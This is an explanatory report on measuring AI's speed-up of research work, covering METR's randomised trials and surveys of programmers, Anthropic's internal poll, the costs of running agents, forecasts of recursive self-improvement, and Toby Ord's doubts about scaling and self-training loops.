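None of these tests measures how much AI speeds up a company's research. That requires knowing what the same people would have done without it. METR tried to measure this in early 2025 with a randomised trial. Sixteen experienced programmers listed tasks from open-source projects they already worked on, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for.

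The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. Their belief implies an uplift of 1.25, while the measured uplift was 0.84, so they overestimated it by a factor of about 1.5.

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) gives these results, in which a negative figure means that AI saved time:

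| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original programmers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of them, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New programmers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The later results suggest that AI had become more useful, but both are also consistent with it having no effect. METR calls the new data unreliable. Many programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut their pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

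Such choices can have a large effect. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks. Seven take ten hours each by hand and nine with AI, and the other three take 20 hours each by hand and two with AI. AI cuts the total time from 130 hours to 69, or by 47%. If the programmer submits only the first seven tasks, the measured saving is only 10%. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. Some programmers also worked on other tasks while an agent was running, which made it hard to record how long each task took.

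Surveys avoid these problems because nobody has to give up AI, but they depend on people's judgement of what they would have done without it. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including programmers, researchers and company founders. It asked them separately how much faster they did their tasks with AI and how much more valuable their work was. The median answer for speed was 3 times. For value, the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR worded the question.

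AI can speed up work more than it raises the work's value, because it changes which tasks people choose. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week. With AI, she spends 20 of them on her main project, where AI doesn't help, and 20 building data displays five times as fast as she could by hand. The same output would have taken 120 hours without AI, so she works three times as fast. But if the displays are worth as much as 30 hours on the main project, her week's work is worth 50 hours instead of 40, an uplift of 1.25.

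METR doubts even the answers about value. Its own staff, who knew about the error in the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group, though they may have overcorrected or do different work. Seven people reported an uplift of at least ten on two or more of the value questions. METR could check the published work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. The sample wasn't representative either, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

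Respondents also estimated that their uplift had been 1.3 in March 2025, during the first trial, which found a slowdown. The two groups were mostly different people doing different work, so both results could be right, but respondents could also have remembered the gain as larger than it was.

The fourfold uplift at Anthropic comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams. They estimated how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI, counting only projects they would have worked on anyway. This should exclude some of the less valuable tasks they took on only because they had AI. The respondents also had a model that most of METR's respondents couldn't use, so part of the difference between the two surveys may be real. But Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. If its staff overestimated by the same factor as METR's programmers,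 the true uplift would be about 2.7. Cunningham and colleagues used the uncorrected figure to estimate the strength of AI feedback.

Uplift also has to cover the price of the agents. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and one in ten was using more than $7,000. The uplift needed to break even depends on what the researcher's time costs:

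| Cost of a researcher per day | Uplift needed at $600 a day | Uplift needed at $7,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| $1,200 | 1.5 | 6.8 |
| $5,000 | 1.12 | 2.4 |

If a researcher costs $1,200 a day, or $150 an hour, the median researcher's agents would be worthwhile only for someone above the bottom of METR's range. OpenAI's researchers probably cost much more than that, and OpenAI pays less for its own models than customers do. But its researchers could have used the same chips for experiments, and if chips are scarce, the real cost of an agent may be higher than these figures.

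### What forecasters expect

Forecasts of recursive self-improvement can seem to disagree more than they do, because forecasters have asked different questions:

| Forecaster | Date | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's panel, superforecasters | 2025 | Effective compute grows three times as fast by 2029 | 8% |
| METR's panel, AI specialists | 2025 | Effective compute grows three times as fast by 2029 | 20% |
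| Jack Clark of Anthropic | 2026 | An AI is able to build its own successor by the end of 2028 | 60% |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 | 35–65% |

Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If it had been growing tenfold a year, tripling the rate would mean 1,000-fold growth in one year, which previously took three. A rush of spending on chips could contribute to such an acceleration without any help from AI researchers, so the question doesn't measure feedback alone.

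Automation doesn't guarantee acceleration, so Clark's 60% is compatible with a much lower probability of tripled growth. Clark can see data that outsiders can't, but also works for a company that benefits when people expect rapid progress.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, moved its forecasts earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). Its forecasters in the update all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave only even odds that it would arrive before 2029. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028.

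The AI Futures Project's main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. Anyone making such an estimate faces the difficulties METR met in its trials, and must also separate the effect of AI from that of extra compute. Tadepalli has argued that growth in research compute explains much of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. If so, the company will need to keep buying more chips to sustain the pace, because better models alone won't be enough.

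The workers in METR's survey expected a slower rise. Their median estimate of uplift rose 54% between March 2025 and March 2026, from 1.3 to 2, but they expected it to rise only 25%, to 2.5, in the following year. They answered before the summer's models came out, and they were predicting their own productivity, which could stay modest even if agents working alone improved quickly.

### Toby Ord's doubts

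The philosopher Toby Ord, who studies risks to humanity's survival, gave several reasons for caution in a 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. One is that, under the scaling laws AI companies had relied on, halving a language model's error takes about a million times as much compute. Doubling the compute reduces the error by only about 3%. Companies often plot such results with cost on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step multiplies the cost by the same factor, so a steep rise in spending can look like steady progress.

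Ord's point applies to better algorithms too. An automated laboratory would have to double algorithmic efficiency about 20 times to halve the error.

But a small fall in error can make a model much more useful, as it did between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Laboratories have also kept finding ways to double efficiency, and Kaplan credits algorithms with most of the recent growth in the capabilities of Anthropic's models. So the scaling laws don't rule out acceleration, but they imply that it would require a great many discoveries, and nobody knows how many remain.

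Ord also drew attention to the cost of running AI. Companies had begun to get better answers by letting models think for longer, which adds to the cost of every use, whereas better training is a one-off expense, like M in the break-even formula. If the first AI that can replace a researcher costs $1,000 an hour to run, a laboratory with $100 million a year to spend could run only about 11 copies around the clock, far short of the huge automated workforce that Eth and Davidson expect.

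By August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of work from agents for every day of work by a person, so price had not kept the number of agents small. But these agents still relied on people for direction, and an agent that didn't might need much more computing time, which would make it more expensive. The cost of running AI at a given level of ability tends to fall as algorithms improve, so a high initial price might delay a large automated workforce without preventing it.

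Companies can also let a model think for a long time about many problems, train a new model to reach the same answers quickly, and repeat the process with the new model. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero used this method to become better at Go than any person. Ord thought a similar loop might take language models far beyond human ability, but might also stall. The rules of Go determine who has won, so each round of training uses reliable results, but an evaluator of research may accept a wrong answer, which the next model then learns to reach faster.
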